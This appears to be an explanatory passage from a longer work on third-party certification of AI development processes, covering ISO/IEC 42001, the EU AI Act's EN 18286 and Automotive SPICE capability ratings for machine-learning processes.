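# Certifying how AI is developed: audited process standards and what they can show

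## What it means to certify a process

In process certification, an independent auditor compares an organisation's methods with a written standard and issues a certificate if they match. Manufacturers have sought such certificates since the 1980s, and software suppliers have undergone similar assessments for almost as long. Standards bodies, legislators and some AI companies now want auditors to be able to certify how AI developers gather training data, test models, decide whether to release them and monitor them afterwards.

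A process certificate for a car manufacturer covers how its factory works, whereas a crash test shows what one car did when it hit a barrier. A buyer who relies on the certificate has to infer that a factory working in this way makes safe cars. Much of the argument about certifying AI development concerns the same inference, from how a product is made to whether it is safe.

### Who assesses, and what to call the result

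The standard terms come from *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Conformity assessment means demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements, though an assessment can also demonstrate that it does not. A specified requirement is any stated need or expectation, whether detailed or general.

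When a company that builds a model for ranking job applicants checks its own work, or hires an outside consultant to check it under the company's control, it carries out a first-party assessment. If an employer considering buying the model sends its own staff to assess the company, that is a second-party assessment, because the employer has a user's interest in the result. A third-party assessor is independent of the company and has no such interest.

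Government inspectors are not classified consistently as second or third parties. ISO/IEC lists regulators who apply product laws to protect the public among its examples of second parties. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the general handbook for auditors, classifies statutory and regulatory audits as third-party. A proposal for "third-party audits" of AI developers may therefore include or exclude government inspection, depending on which usage it follows.

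In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, certification is a third party's statement that an object has been shown to meet the requirements. A company's statement about itself is a "declaration", and a customer's statement has no special name. The distinction matters for the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, which sets extra requirements for high-risk systems, including many used in employment. *An Open Knowledge Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements* (Hernandez, Golpayegani and Lewis, 2024) says that providers of such systems can show compliance either by certifying themselves or by going to a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated for the task. "Self-certification" is a contradiction in ISO/IEC's terms, because a company that assesses itself can only issue a declaration.

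Certifiers can themselves be accredited, which means that an accreditation body has examined them and attests that they are competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of assessment. The company that hires a certifier can be certified but not accredited.

### Four things an assessor can examine

Almost anything can be the object of a conformity assessment; ISO/IEC's examples include products, processes, data, claims, persons and whole organisations. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) likewise stresses that the subject of an AI audit can be a person, an organisational unit or a technical system. It treats these audits as complementary, because some requirements in the AI Act, then still a proposal, concerned how providers behave and others the technical properties of a system. An auditor at the hiring company would do quite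 different work in each case.

An auditor of the finished AI system would test the ranking model itself. The auditor might submit several thousand applications and compare how often men and women reach the shortlist, or change only the name on a résumé and see whether its rank changes. *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (Freiberger and Buchmann, 2024) uses a résumé filter that prefers male applicants as its example of unfair allocation. The auditor's results apply to one version of the model and one set of inputs. If the company retrains the model the following month, the results describe a version that is no longer in use.

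ISO defines a process as a set of interacting activities that use inputs to deliver an intended result. In bias testing before release, for example, the inputs are a candidate model and a test set, and the result is a report that supports a release decision. An auditor can check this process by asking for the written procedure, picking some of last year's releases, looking for the matching reports and finding out what happened when a model failed, without needing to run the test. The audit result may not reflect the quality of the model. A company can follow its procedure perfectly and still release a biased model if its pass mark is lax, or fail the audit with a fair model because nobody kept the reports.

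The management system is the wider set of policies, objectives, roles and processes through which the company directs its work. The auditor asks who decided that bias testing was necessary, whether senior managers look at the results, who has the authority to stop a release, and how a complaint from a rejected applicant reaches the engineers. The international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, applies at this level. ISO allows a management system to cover a whole organisation or only some of its functions, so a buyer has to check that the certificate's scope includes the team that built the hiring model.

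Finally, an assessor can examine a person, such as the engineer who signs off the bias test. Freiberger and Buchmann interviewed 14 practitioners and researchers in language processing and algorithmic fairness, three of whom proposed certifying individuals instead of processes. A standard for bodies that certify people, ISO/IEC 17024, already exists. iTeh's *March 2026* (2026), a bulletin from a standards distributor, describes a new edition with rules on examinations, appeals and the use of AI in the certification process. A personal certificate is evidence of what the engineer can do, but not of whether the company lets the engineer do it. If the engineer leaves, the company no longer has a certified person in that role unless it hires or certifies another.

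### From requirement to certificate

Certifiers of management systems follow a common procedure, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which Standards Malaysia's *Conformity assessment* (2017) reproduces unchanged as a national standard. The procedure shows most clearly how an audit leads from a requirement to a certificate.

Auditors start with the requirements, because they cannot know which information is relevant until they know what they are checking. Suppose the standard requires the hiring company to test every model for bias before release. The auditors also check whether the company follows the processes it has defined for itself. If its manual specifies a test on 5,000 applications and a second signature, the auditors check for both. A competitor whose manual specifies less can be certified against the same standard.

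The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors read the company's documentation, talk to its staff and judge whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2 they visit the site to check whether the company has put the system into practice and whether the system works. They interview people, observe activities and review documents, such as the written procedure for what should happen before a release, and records, such as a dated test report showing what did happen before the release in March. An interview might reveal that testers rerun a failed test until it passes, which no document would mention.

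ISO defines audit evidence as "records, statements of fact or other information" that are relevant to the audit criteria and can be verified. If a tester says the team always runs the bias test, that statement becomes evidence only once the auditors can check it, for instance against the test reports.

They will not check it against all the reports. Audits rest on samples, since auditors have limited time, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 notes that an audit is for this reason no guarantee of complete conformity. A small calculation shows how much can slip through. Say the company released 40 model versions last year and skipped the bias test on four of them. If the auditors choose six releases at random, the chance that their sample contains none of the four is

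(34 × 33 × 32 × 31) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.51.

Auditors are slightly more likely than not to miss the problem entirely. If they have reason to suspect hurried releases, they can choose their sample accordingly and have a better chance of finding it, which is one reason their competence matters.

Auditors compare the evidence with the criteria to reach their findings. A finding of nonconformity means that the company has not fulfilled a requirement. The auditors have to identify the specific requirement and set out the evidence, and they may not record the nonconformity as an "opportunity for improvement" instead. They also grade it as minor or major. One missing report would probably be a minor nonconformity, which leaves the system able to achieve its intended results. A major nonconformity impairs that ability, for example where there is serious doubt that the company controls its releases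 at all. Several minor lapses against the same requirement can add up to a major one, so if the auditors did find all four untested releases, the grade would depend on whether they judged the lapses to be isolated or systematic.

The company has to work out for itself why releases went ahead untested, run the missing tests and change whatever let those releases through. The auditors must not suggest causes or solutions, which keeps them from later judging their own advice. The certification body then checks whether the changes worked. The audit team recommends for or against a certificate, and the certification body decides. If it grants one, it returns for a surveillance audit at least once every calendar year, except in years when the company seeks recertification. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the company no longer meets the requirements.

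The resulting certificate means only that the management system conforms to the standard, that the company has implemented it effectively, and that the system can consistently achieve the policy and objectives the company has set for itself. The company remains responsible for achieving those objectives, and under ISO/IEC 17021-1 a certification audit is not an audit of legal compliance. An applicant whom the model has wrongly rejected could not treat the certificate as a guarantee.

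### Where the idea comes from

The practice grew out of purchasing. In the decades after the Second World War, military buyers began to require suppliers to run documented quality systems, because inspecting finished goods was expensive and caught defects late. Britain published a general standard, BS 5750, in 1979, and ISO followed with the ISO 9000 family in 1987. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing quality systems* (1990) then gave auditors a method for checking that a firm had the elements of a quality system and had implemented them. A buyer could now rely on one certificate instead of sending inspectors to every factory. The current edition of ISO 9000, *Quality management* (2026), is still intended partly for customers who want confidence that a supplier can consistently meet their requirements. Certifiers audit against a companion standard, ISO 9001. In *ISO 9001:2026 Published on September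 16, 2026*, NSF expects organisations certified under the 2015 edition to have about three years to move to the new one.

The US Department of Defense depended on software contractors whose programs often arrived late, over budget and full of faults. It could not choose between bidders by inspecting their code, because the code did not exist when it awarded a contract, and there was too much to read once it did. In 1986 the Software Engineering Institute, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that the department funds, began work on a way to assess contractors by how they worked. This led to the Capability Maturity Model of 1991, which sorted organisations into five levels according to how well they defined, measured and improved their development processes. It was based on the premise that the quality of software depends largely on the quality of the process that produced it.

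### Why it appeals for AI

Buyers of AI face a worse form of the same difficulty. An employer sees the hiring model's rankings, and a rejected applicant sees only a letter. Neither can find out which CVs the developer trained the model on, which tests the model failed during development, or who approved it despite those failures. Freiberger and Buchmann conclude that users and affected people cannot in practice verify fairness for themselves, and present certification as a way to narrow the gap between what the developer knows and what everyone else knows.

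A patient expert could at least follow the code that the Pentagon's contractors wrote. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) explains why a learned model is harder to inspect. A human specifies the logic of conventional software, but a machine learning developer specifies only a framework, and the model learns the rest from data. The result is often a black box that gives answers without reasons. A certifier therefore has to check both whether the model works and whether the training and test data represent the people on whom the company will use it. The paper adds that this is difficult because developers often turn to machine learning when a problem is too complex to formulate by hand. For example, there may be no full specification of a good applicant to test the ranking against.

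If the hiring model makes no mistakes in a test on 1,000 applications drawn at random, a statistician can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.3%. That figure applies only to applications like the ones in the sample, not to those from another country or from people who have learned to write CVs that the model scores highly. An audit of the company's processes can address questions the test can't answer, such as whether anyone would notice the model's errors and act on them. But the audit's evidence is indirect, and auditors also rely on samples.

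### What is in dispute

People who want AI developers to be checked disagree about what to check. Those who follow the ISO 9001 tradition would certify the management system, because they expect a company with clear responsibilities and regular reviews to catch problems that no standard-setter foresaw. Those who follow the Capability Maturity Model would rate each development process separately on a scale, so a company could score well for testing and badly for monitoring. Another proposal is to audit frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, against their own published safety frameworks. Critics of all three approaches would rather judge the AI system directly, because its output affects people, for example when it ranks applicants, and an orderly process may still produce a bad system.

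Evidence can settle some of this disagreement. If little of what matters in AI development can be counted, auditors will have to rely on judgement, and it will matter whether two of them would judge alike. ISO's guidelines aim for auditors "working independently from one another" to reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances, but it takes evidence to show how often they do. Agreement between auditors would be of little use if companies that conform to a standard built no better systems than companies that ignore it. The value of an audit also depends on whether outsiders can rely on an auditor paid by the company under audit.

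## Certifying the management system: ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286

Standards bodies and certification bodies generally want auditors to examine how an organisation manages AI, and to leave the testing of individual models to the organisation. Two standards take this approach. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 for any organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286 in 2026 for companies that must comply with the EU's AI Act. The standards overlap a good deal, but a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate still has to do more to meet EN 18286, and more again to meet the Act.

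### Why certify the management

A management system's rules bind the hiring company's staff whatever they are building, so the rules cover the next version of its ranking model and any interview chatbot it later decides to build. An assessor who tests the ranking model itself has to start again with each new version.

For the same reason, the rules can still apply when the technology changes. A duty to work out who might be harmed before a launch makes sense for both a simple statistical model and an agent that reads CVs and writes to candidates, whereas a duty to run one particular bias test on a ranked list may make no sense for the agent. An organisation's size also matters less than one might expect, since a bank can give a committee the authority to stop a release and a start-up with ten employees can give it to one engineer.

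The strongest argument is that the company's engineers already know things a regulator or standards committee would have to find out, such as which data they left out and which customers use the ranking to reject people automatically. The regulator or committee would have to do this for thousands of companies, and its information would soon be out of date. It may be better to make the company look for its own risks and show what it did about them.

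The legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer set out the theory behind this idea in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). They sorted rules by the stage of production at which government intervenes. Technology-based rules prescribe what a firm must do, such as fitting a certain filter. Performance-based rules prescribe the result, such as a limit on emissions, and let the firm choose the means. Management-based rules require the firm to plan by identifying its hazards, choosing measures against them, and monitoring whether those measures work.

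Each kind works best under certain conditions. If firms are similar, a regulator can find a good technology and require all of them to use it. If inspectors can measure the output cheaply, the regulator can set a limit and ignore the method. Coglianese and Lazer argued that management-based rules work best when neither condition holds. Food safety was one of their main examples. American meat and seafood processors have to identify the points at which contamination could enter, set limits for each point and keep records, partly because inspectors can't see bacteria or test every fish.

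AI developers differ more than fish processors do, and the harms of their products are often harder to measure. In *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Colton Crum argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed barriers. They would instead have regulators require firms to anticipate harms and react to them, a flexible duty they compare to a leash. That duty restrains a firm only if someone enforces it. A company that must list its own risks has a reason to list few, since each one creates work. The regulator, or the certifier in its place, must be able to tell a serious plan from a perfunctory one, which takes some of the expertise the approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

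### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the order in which a company would set up the system:

- Clause 4: the company works out its situation, its role (whether it develops, supplies or uses AI), whose expectations matter, and the scope of the system.
- Clause 5: top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
- Clause 6: the company sets objectives, assesses its risks, decides how to treat them, and defines a way to assess the impact of its AI systems on people.
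- Clause 7: it provides resources, competent staff, communication and documents.
- Clause 8: it carries out what it planned under clause 6.
- Clause 9: it monitors the system, audits it internally, and puts the results before top management.
- Clause 10: it corrects nonconformities and improves the system.

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO 9001 and the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001. A company already certified to either can reuse its document control, internal audits and management reviews, which makes ISO/IEC 42001 cheaper to adopt. But the shared structure also means that much of what the auditor checks has little to do with AI.

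The material specific to AI is mostly in Annex A, which lists 38 controls. A control is a policy, procedure or technical measure meant to change a risk. The controls are grouped under nine headings: AI policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system life cycle, data, information for interested parties, the use of AI systems, and relations with suppliers and customers. Under the data heading, for instance, a company documents where its data came from and how it judged their quality.

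A company doesn't have to adopt all 38 controls. It assesses its risks, decides which controls it needs, and compares them with Annex A to check for omissions. It may also add its own controls. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has chosen and explains why it included or left out each control in Annex A. An auditor would probably let a retailer that buys all its models leave out most of the controls on model development. If the hiring company left out the controls on data quality, the auditor should require a very good reason.

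Two companies with identical-looking certificates can therefore operate quite different controls. To compare them, a buyer has to ask each company for its statement of applicability.

A certificate lasts three years. The certification body issues it after the same two-stage audit used for any management system. In stage 1, the auditors concentrate on the scope, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability, because mistakes there affect everything else. In stage 2, they check whether the company applies the chosen controls in its daily work. Surveillance audits in the following two years cover parts of the system, and a recertification audit before the certificate expires covers all of it. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets extra rules for bodies that certify AI management systems.

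An AI company can release several generations of a model between two annual audit visits. To cover this gap, the standard requires the company to check itself through internal audits and assessments triggered by changes to the system. The auditor then checks whether those assessments took place.

### One requirement, from text to finding

For example, clause 6.1.4 requires the company to define a process for assessing how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies, in both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Clause 8.4 requires it to carry out these impact assessments at planned intervals and whenever it proposes a significant change, and to keep the results. Four controls in Annex A add detail on the assessment process, its documentation, effects on individuals and groups, and effects on society.

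The hiring company turns this into a procedure. A product manager and a lawyer complete an assessment for every new product and every significant change, which the procedure defines as a new group of applicants or a new kind of input. In stage 1, an auditor reads the procedure and finds that it does not cover foreseeable misuse, such as an employer rejecting the bottom half of the list without reading it. The auditor reports this as a concern that could become a nonconformity in stage 2, and the company adds a section on misuse.

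In stage 2 the auditor starts from the release log, which shows that the company began to rank applicants for warehouse jobs in March. The latest impact assessment dates from the previous June and covers only office jobs. The product manager remembers a meeting about the warehouse release, but nobody took minutes. The auditor records a minor nonconformity. The requirement comes from clause 8.4 and the company's own definition of a significant change, and the evidence is the log and the date of the assessment.

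Suppose instead that the company did complete an assessment in March, and concluded in half a page that warehouse applicants faced no particular risk. Many of them may write their CVs in a second language, and the model may mark them down for it. The auditor can ask what the conclusion is based on, whether the two assessors were competent, and whether they followed the procedure. These questions can expose carelessness. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on acceptable harm, and ISO/IEC 42005, the 2025 guidance on impact assessments, creates no requirements. An auditor therefore has little ground to fail an assessment that followed the procedure but reached the wrong conclusion. People who would rather test the AI system itself see this as the central defect of such certificates.

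### What the certificates cover

Several large AI companies obtained certificates soon after ISO/IEC 42001 came out. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 for four services: Bedrock, through which customers use language models; Q Business, an assistant for office work; Textract, which reads documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a certificate for its AI management system in January 2025. Schellman, a US certification body, issued both. Microsoft obtained one in 2025 for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, its assistants for office software.

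Amazon's four services are a small part of what the company does with AI. Clause 4 of the standard allows this because it lets a company set the scope, and the certification body only has to make sure that the stated scope does not mislead. The claim that a management certificate covers every project is therefore true only of projects inside the scope. A scope limited to named products can leave out a research model that the company uses internally but doesn't sell.

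What a certificate covers also depends on the company's role. When customers use Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, Amazon's certificate concerns how Amazon runs the service and deals with its suppliers. Anthropic does the training, so that would have to fall within the scope of Anthropic's certificate. Someone who reads "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on a web page can't tell which of these activities an auditor has examined.

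### The European route

Article 17 of the EU AI Act will soon require every provider of a high-risk AI system to have a documented quality management system. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name.

Article 17(1) lists thirteen elements. The provider needs a strategy for complying with the Act, procedures for design, development and testing, and technical specifications. It has to manage its data and its risks, monitor the system after sale, and report serious incidents. The rest covers communication with authorities, record-keeping, resources (including security of supply) and a framework that makes named people accountable. Most of this fits what Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation. Unlike under the voluntary standard, the provider can't use its own risk assessment to justify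 leaving out an element.

Article 43 determines who checks that a system complies with the Act. The hiring company must assess itself, although Hernandez and colleagues described a choice between self-assessment and a notified body. For most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including employment, education and credit, the provider follows the internal control procedure in Annex VI. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines its technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements, and checks that its design process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. Then it signs a declaration. No outsider needs to see any of this before the system goes on sale, but authorities can investigate later.

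Providers of biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, can choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body under Annex VII if they have fully applied harmonised standards (or common specifications, which the Commission adopts as substitutes). If suitable standards don't exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, Annex VII is compulsory.

The EU's legislators evidently thought that biometrics needed more than an audit of management. Under Annex VII, the notified body approves the quality management system and audits it periodically, much as an ISO certifier would, but it also examines the technical documentation of the particular AI system, with access to the training and testing data sets. It can demand further tests or run its own, and if all other reasonable means have failed, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters.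 An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor has no comparable power.

AI in products that already have safety laws, such as medical devices, is assessed under the procedure in those laws. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, clarifies that containing high-risk AI does not by itself mean a product needs a notified body. If the product's safety law lets the manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead, the manufacturer can still do so.

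The amendment also deals with a shortage of assessors. For 18 months from 27 July 2026, notified bodies designated under a product law may, under certain conditions, assess the AI in products covered by that law. That period ends in January 2028, but the duties for such products begin only in August 2028, so bodies that want to do this work when it becomes compulsory will need a designation under the AI Act.

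### When the system changes

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate remains valid when a provider releases a new version of a product, because it covers the management system. The AI Act is stricter. Article 43(4) requires a provider to repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification, whether the provider intends to distribute the modified system further or the current customer continues to use it. A change to a system already on the market or in use is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the initial assessment and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements, or if it changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

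This rule alone would be hard on the hiring company, which retrains its model every month, but the Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation at the first assessment. The company could document a monthly retraining on recent applications, with fixed tests and limits that each new version must meet. A version that met them would need no new assessment. If the company also began to score recorded job interviews, it would change the system's purpose and need a new assessment.

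This gives the company a reason to describe its future changes as broadly as it can. Under internal control, the company also decides whether a given change was foreseen.

### What EN 18286 adds

EN 18286 turns Article 17 into requirements that a company can follow clause by clause. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, describes them as controls that organisations can "implement and audit". BSI, a British certification body with an interest in the market, presents the standard as a way to bring the Act's scattered duties into one framework.

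CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft released for comment, adapts ISO/IEC 42001's subclauses on management responsibility, policy and objectives, and copies the one on documenting nonconformities unchanged. Its purpose is different, however, because it defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements, whereas ISO 9001's idea of quality includes customers' expectations. A hiring model that satisfies employers but breaks the AI Act therefore does not meet the draft's definition of quality.

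| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286, as drafted |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Any organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI | Providers of AI systems |
| Meaning of "risk" | The effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad | The probability and severity of harm to people, their rights, property or the environment |
| Yardstick | The company's own AI policy and objectives | The AI Act and other rules that apply |
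| Choice of measures | The company selects controls and justifies omissions | The company selects technical means, but has to cover every legal requirement that applies |
| After a fault | Correct it, remove the cause and keep records | The same, and inform authorities, distributors and users where applicable |
| Effect in EU law | None | A presumption of conformity, within limits |

The entry on risk matters most. A company applying ISO/IEC 42001 must consider harm to applicants in its impact assessment, but it then weighs the result under risk criteria it sets itself. The European draft treats harm to people as the risk to be managed.

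The draft requires the provider to have a strategy for regulatory compliance, which has no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001. The strategy covers the Act's essential requirements one by one: risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For each requirement, the provider can follow a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited, a common specification, some other standard, or a solution of its own. In the last two cases, it must justify the choice and supply objective evidence that the method meets the requirement. Gaps in the strategy are easy to see, so an auditor can check it.

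The draft also counts a quality management system as effective only when both it and the AI systems in its scope align with the standard's requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. If the investigation of a serious incident shows that the management system is inadequate, the provider has to review it without waiting for the next planned review. These requirements partly answer, at least on paper, the objection that a company with orderly processes can still sell a harmful product.

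Other parts of the draft are optional. An annex describes how to consult the people whom a system might harm, from the first idea through to testing, but it is informative, so a company can ignore it and still conform. The draft also says a provider "can" set up a channel for staff to report concerns without fear of reprisal, but doesn't require one. Both measures might reveal risks that managers would rather not hear about, so they address the weakness in Coglianese and Crum's leash approach.

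### From standard to legal presumption

A European standard gains special legal force only when the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, officials attend the drafting committee's meetings but don't take part in the drafting, and the Commission reviews the content of each finished standard before citing it.

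The Commission has cited EN 18286 as a harmonised standard. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 gave it that status on 14 October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* dates the Commission's public announcement to 19 October. iTeh Standards' sales page for the standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists it as "Not Harmonized", but that entry dates from June, before the citation.

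EN 18286 has a rather modest legal reach, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says "This standard changes everything". In the draft, Annex ZA, the part of a harmonised standard that matches its clauses with the law, covered only Article 17(1), the first sentence of Article 11(1), and Article 72, on monitoring after sale. The Article 11 sentence requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date. Nothing in the annex supports a presumption that the training data are good enough, that a human can intervene, or that the system is accurate.

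Risk management shows how little the presumption can carry on its own. Article 17 requires the quality management system to include a risk management system. In the draft's Annex ZA this point came with a condition: the provider must use a risk management system that complies with Article 9. EN 18286 supplies the place for it but no proof that what the provider puts there is adequate. The draft pointed to separate standards for the rest:

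- prEN 18228 for risk management
- prEN 18284 for the quality of data sets
- prEN 18229, in two parts, for logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness
- prEN 18282 for cybersecurity

EN 18286 alone does not meet the condition in Article 43, so providers of biometric systems cannot opt for internal control until the Commission cites the standards that cover these requirements or adopts common specifications in their place.

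It is also not certain that the presumption covers Article 17 at all. In its 2025 request to the standards bodies, the European Commission restated Article 40 of the Act as giving a presumption of conformity with "the essential requirements set out in Articles 9 to 15". Read literally, that excludes Article 17, and the presumption would apply only to the sentence from Article 11. CMS took the broader view that a provider gains the presumption for everything in Annex ZA, and the Commission presumably agrees, since it cited a standard that is almost entirely about Article 17. A court would make the final decision, so a cautious provider would keep evidence that it meets Article 17 directly, as well as evidence that it follows the standard.

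A provider gains the presumption by following the standard and doesn't need a certificate. A certification body may still sell audits against EN 18286, and a company may find the resulting certificate useful for reassuring customers. But under internal control the certificate doesn't replace the provider's own assessment, and under Annex VII only a notified body's approval counts.

Much of the law's practical content sits in such standards, so it matters who writes them. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says that ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, contributed from the beginning and argued for clear requirements. The process is still hard for outsiders to follow. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called in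 November 2026 for the standards bodies to develop AI standards more openly.

### When the duties apply

The standards were late, and the legislators postponed the deadlines. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 states that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected because of delays in preparing standards and in setting up national arrangements for conformity assessment. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) reports that the duties for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products follow in August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, also shows the Act taking full effect in 2028.

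The amendment is also relevant to the claim that a management standard suits firms of any size. The original Act let only microenterprises set up a simplified quality management system. The EU has now extended this option to all small and medium-sized enterprises, which make up most of its companies. Article 17(2) already required the system to be proportionate to the provider's size, but the draft's Annex ZA listed that paragraph as "Not covered". A small provider that adopts EN 18286 in full can therefore rely on the standard for what the system must contain, but it has to judge for itself how much it may simplify the system, and defend that judgment if an authority asks.

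## Rating each development process on a capability scale

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate reports a single result for a whole management system. Suppose the hiring company tests its models thoroughly but keeps poor records of its training data, while a competitor has excellent data but rushes its tests. If neither has a major nonconformity, both can hold the same certificate, and an employer choosing between them can't tell from it where each is weak.

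Engineers in software and the car industry have long preferred to grade each process separately. A carmaker that buys software for a braking system wants to know which parts of the supplier's work are weak, so it can demand improvements or supervise those parts more closely. It also wants to know whether a supplier that did good work once could repeat it with different staff and a tighter deadline, which a simple pass doesn't show.

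### Two axes

The Capability Maturity Model gave a single level to a whole organisation. In the early 1990s an international group of software engineers began a project called SPICE to write a common standard for assessing individual processes. Their work became ISO/IEC 15504, which ISO and IEC have since replaced with a family of standards. One of these, ISO/IEC 33020, contains the capability scale.

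One axis lists the processes, such as training or testing a model, and the other is capability, from level 0 to level 5. Each process has a purpose and a set of outcomes that show whether the organisation has achieved the purpose. An assessor gives each process its own level, which produces a profile such as level 2 for testing, level 1 for training and level 0 for managing data.

The car industry's adaptation is Automotive SPICE, which comes from VDA QMC, the quality management centre of the German automotive industry association. VDA QMC's *Automotive SPICE Process Assessment / Reference Model* (2023), version 4.0 of the model, divides the levels into nine attributes that assessors rate:

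| Level | Meaning | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Incomplete | The process is missing or fails to achieve its purpose | None |
| 1. Performed | The process achieves its purpose | Process performance |
| 2. Managed | The team plans, monitors and adjusts the work, and controls what it produces | Performance management; work product management |
| 3. Established | The team follows a defined process that can achieve the outcomes | Process definition; process deployment |
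| 4. Predictable | The process runs within defined limits, and staff use measurements to find and correct unusual variation | Quantitative analysis; quantitative control |
| 5. Innovating | The organisation keeps improving the predictable process as its own circumstances change | Process innovation; innovation implementation |

All the attributes except process performance are the same for every process. For example, an assessor asks the same questions about planning whether the team is writing requirements or labelling photographs.

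### From ratings to a level

Assessors rate each attribute as Not, Partially, Largely or Fully achieved. Each rating corresponds to a percentage band:

| Rating | Achievement |
|---|---|
| Not achieved (N) | 0 to 15% |
| Partially achieved (P) | Over 15% to 50% |
| Largely achieved (L) | Over 50% to 85% |
| Fully achieved (F) | Over 85% to 100% |

Assessors who want finer grades can split each of the two middle bands in half, at 32.5% and 67.5%. VDA QMC describes a rating as a judgement. The assessor decides how much of the attribute the evidence supports, rather than calculating a percentage. The SPICE project ran trials to find out how far assessors would agree.

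A process reaches level *k* if two conditions hold:

- every attribute of level *k* is Largely or Fully achieved
- every attribute of the levels below *k* is Fully achieved.

Its capability level is the highest *k* for which both are true. To go beyond an attribute's level, the supplier therefore has to meet a higher standard on that attribute. If process performance is at 80%, the process stays at level 1 however well the team plans its work, but at 86% it could go higher. The rule is sensible because there is little point in managing work that doesn't yet achieve its purpose, but it means a few percentage points near a boundary can determine whether a process can move up a level.

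The rating can also depend on how the assessor combines evidence. VDA QMC takes three rating methods from ISO/IEC 33020. An assessor can rate every outcome in every project and aggregate the ratings, rate each attribute in every project and aggregate those ratings, or rate each attribute once across all the projects without aggregation. The lead assessor chooses the method and must record it.

Suppose a training process has five outcomes, and the assessor rates four at 100% and the fifth, tracing the data to its requirements, at 40%. The plain average is 88%, which counts as Fully achieved. But the definition of Fully achieved excludes any significant weakness, and an assessor who judged the attribute as a whole might well consider the gap in traceability significant and rate the attribute Largely achieved. The choice between these two methods could decide whether the process can rise above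 level 1.

### The machine learning processes

Version 4.0 of Automotive SPICE was the first to include processes for machine learning, with four for engineering (MLE.1 to MLE.4) and one for data (SUP.11). For level 1, an assessor looks for "base practices", the activities that lead to a process's outcomes, and for the information those activities should produce.

| Process | What the developer has to do | What the assessor looks for |
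|---|---|---|
| MLE.1 Requirements analysis | Specify what the model must do and what data it needs | Prioritised requirements, an analysis of them, links to the software requirements |
| MLE.2 Architecture | Design the model and the processing before and after it | A description of the architecture, starting values for training settings, an analysis of the design |
| MLE.3 Training | Optimise the model until it meets the requirements | A training approach, the data set, the trained model and its final settings |
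| MLE.4 Model testing | Show that the model meets the requirements, both as trained and as deployed | A test approach, a separate test data set, results, the deployed model |
| SUP.11 Data management | Collect and process data, check their quality and supply them to the other processes | A data management system, quality criteria, the processed data |

A supplier might train a model to detect pedestrians in images from a car's camera. Under MLE.1, it specifies which conditions the data must cover and in what proportions, such as the share of images showing rain or darkness. Under SUP.11, it collects and labels images to match, and takes steps against bias, such as a sample with too few older people. MLE.3 requires it to choose training data from this collection according to a written approach, which includes criteria for when training can stop. MLE.4 forbids training on the test images.

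VDA QMC also requires the supplier to test both the trained model and the version deployed in the car, because the model is trained on powerful computers but runs in the car on a small chip, where it may behave differently. It requires links in both directions between requirements, data and tests, but warns that a link doesn't prove that the linked items are consistent. An assessor should open a few of the links and compare the items they connect.

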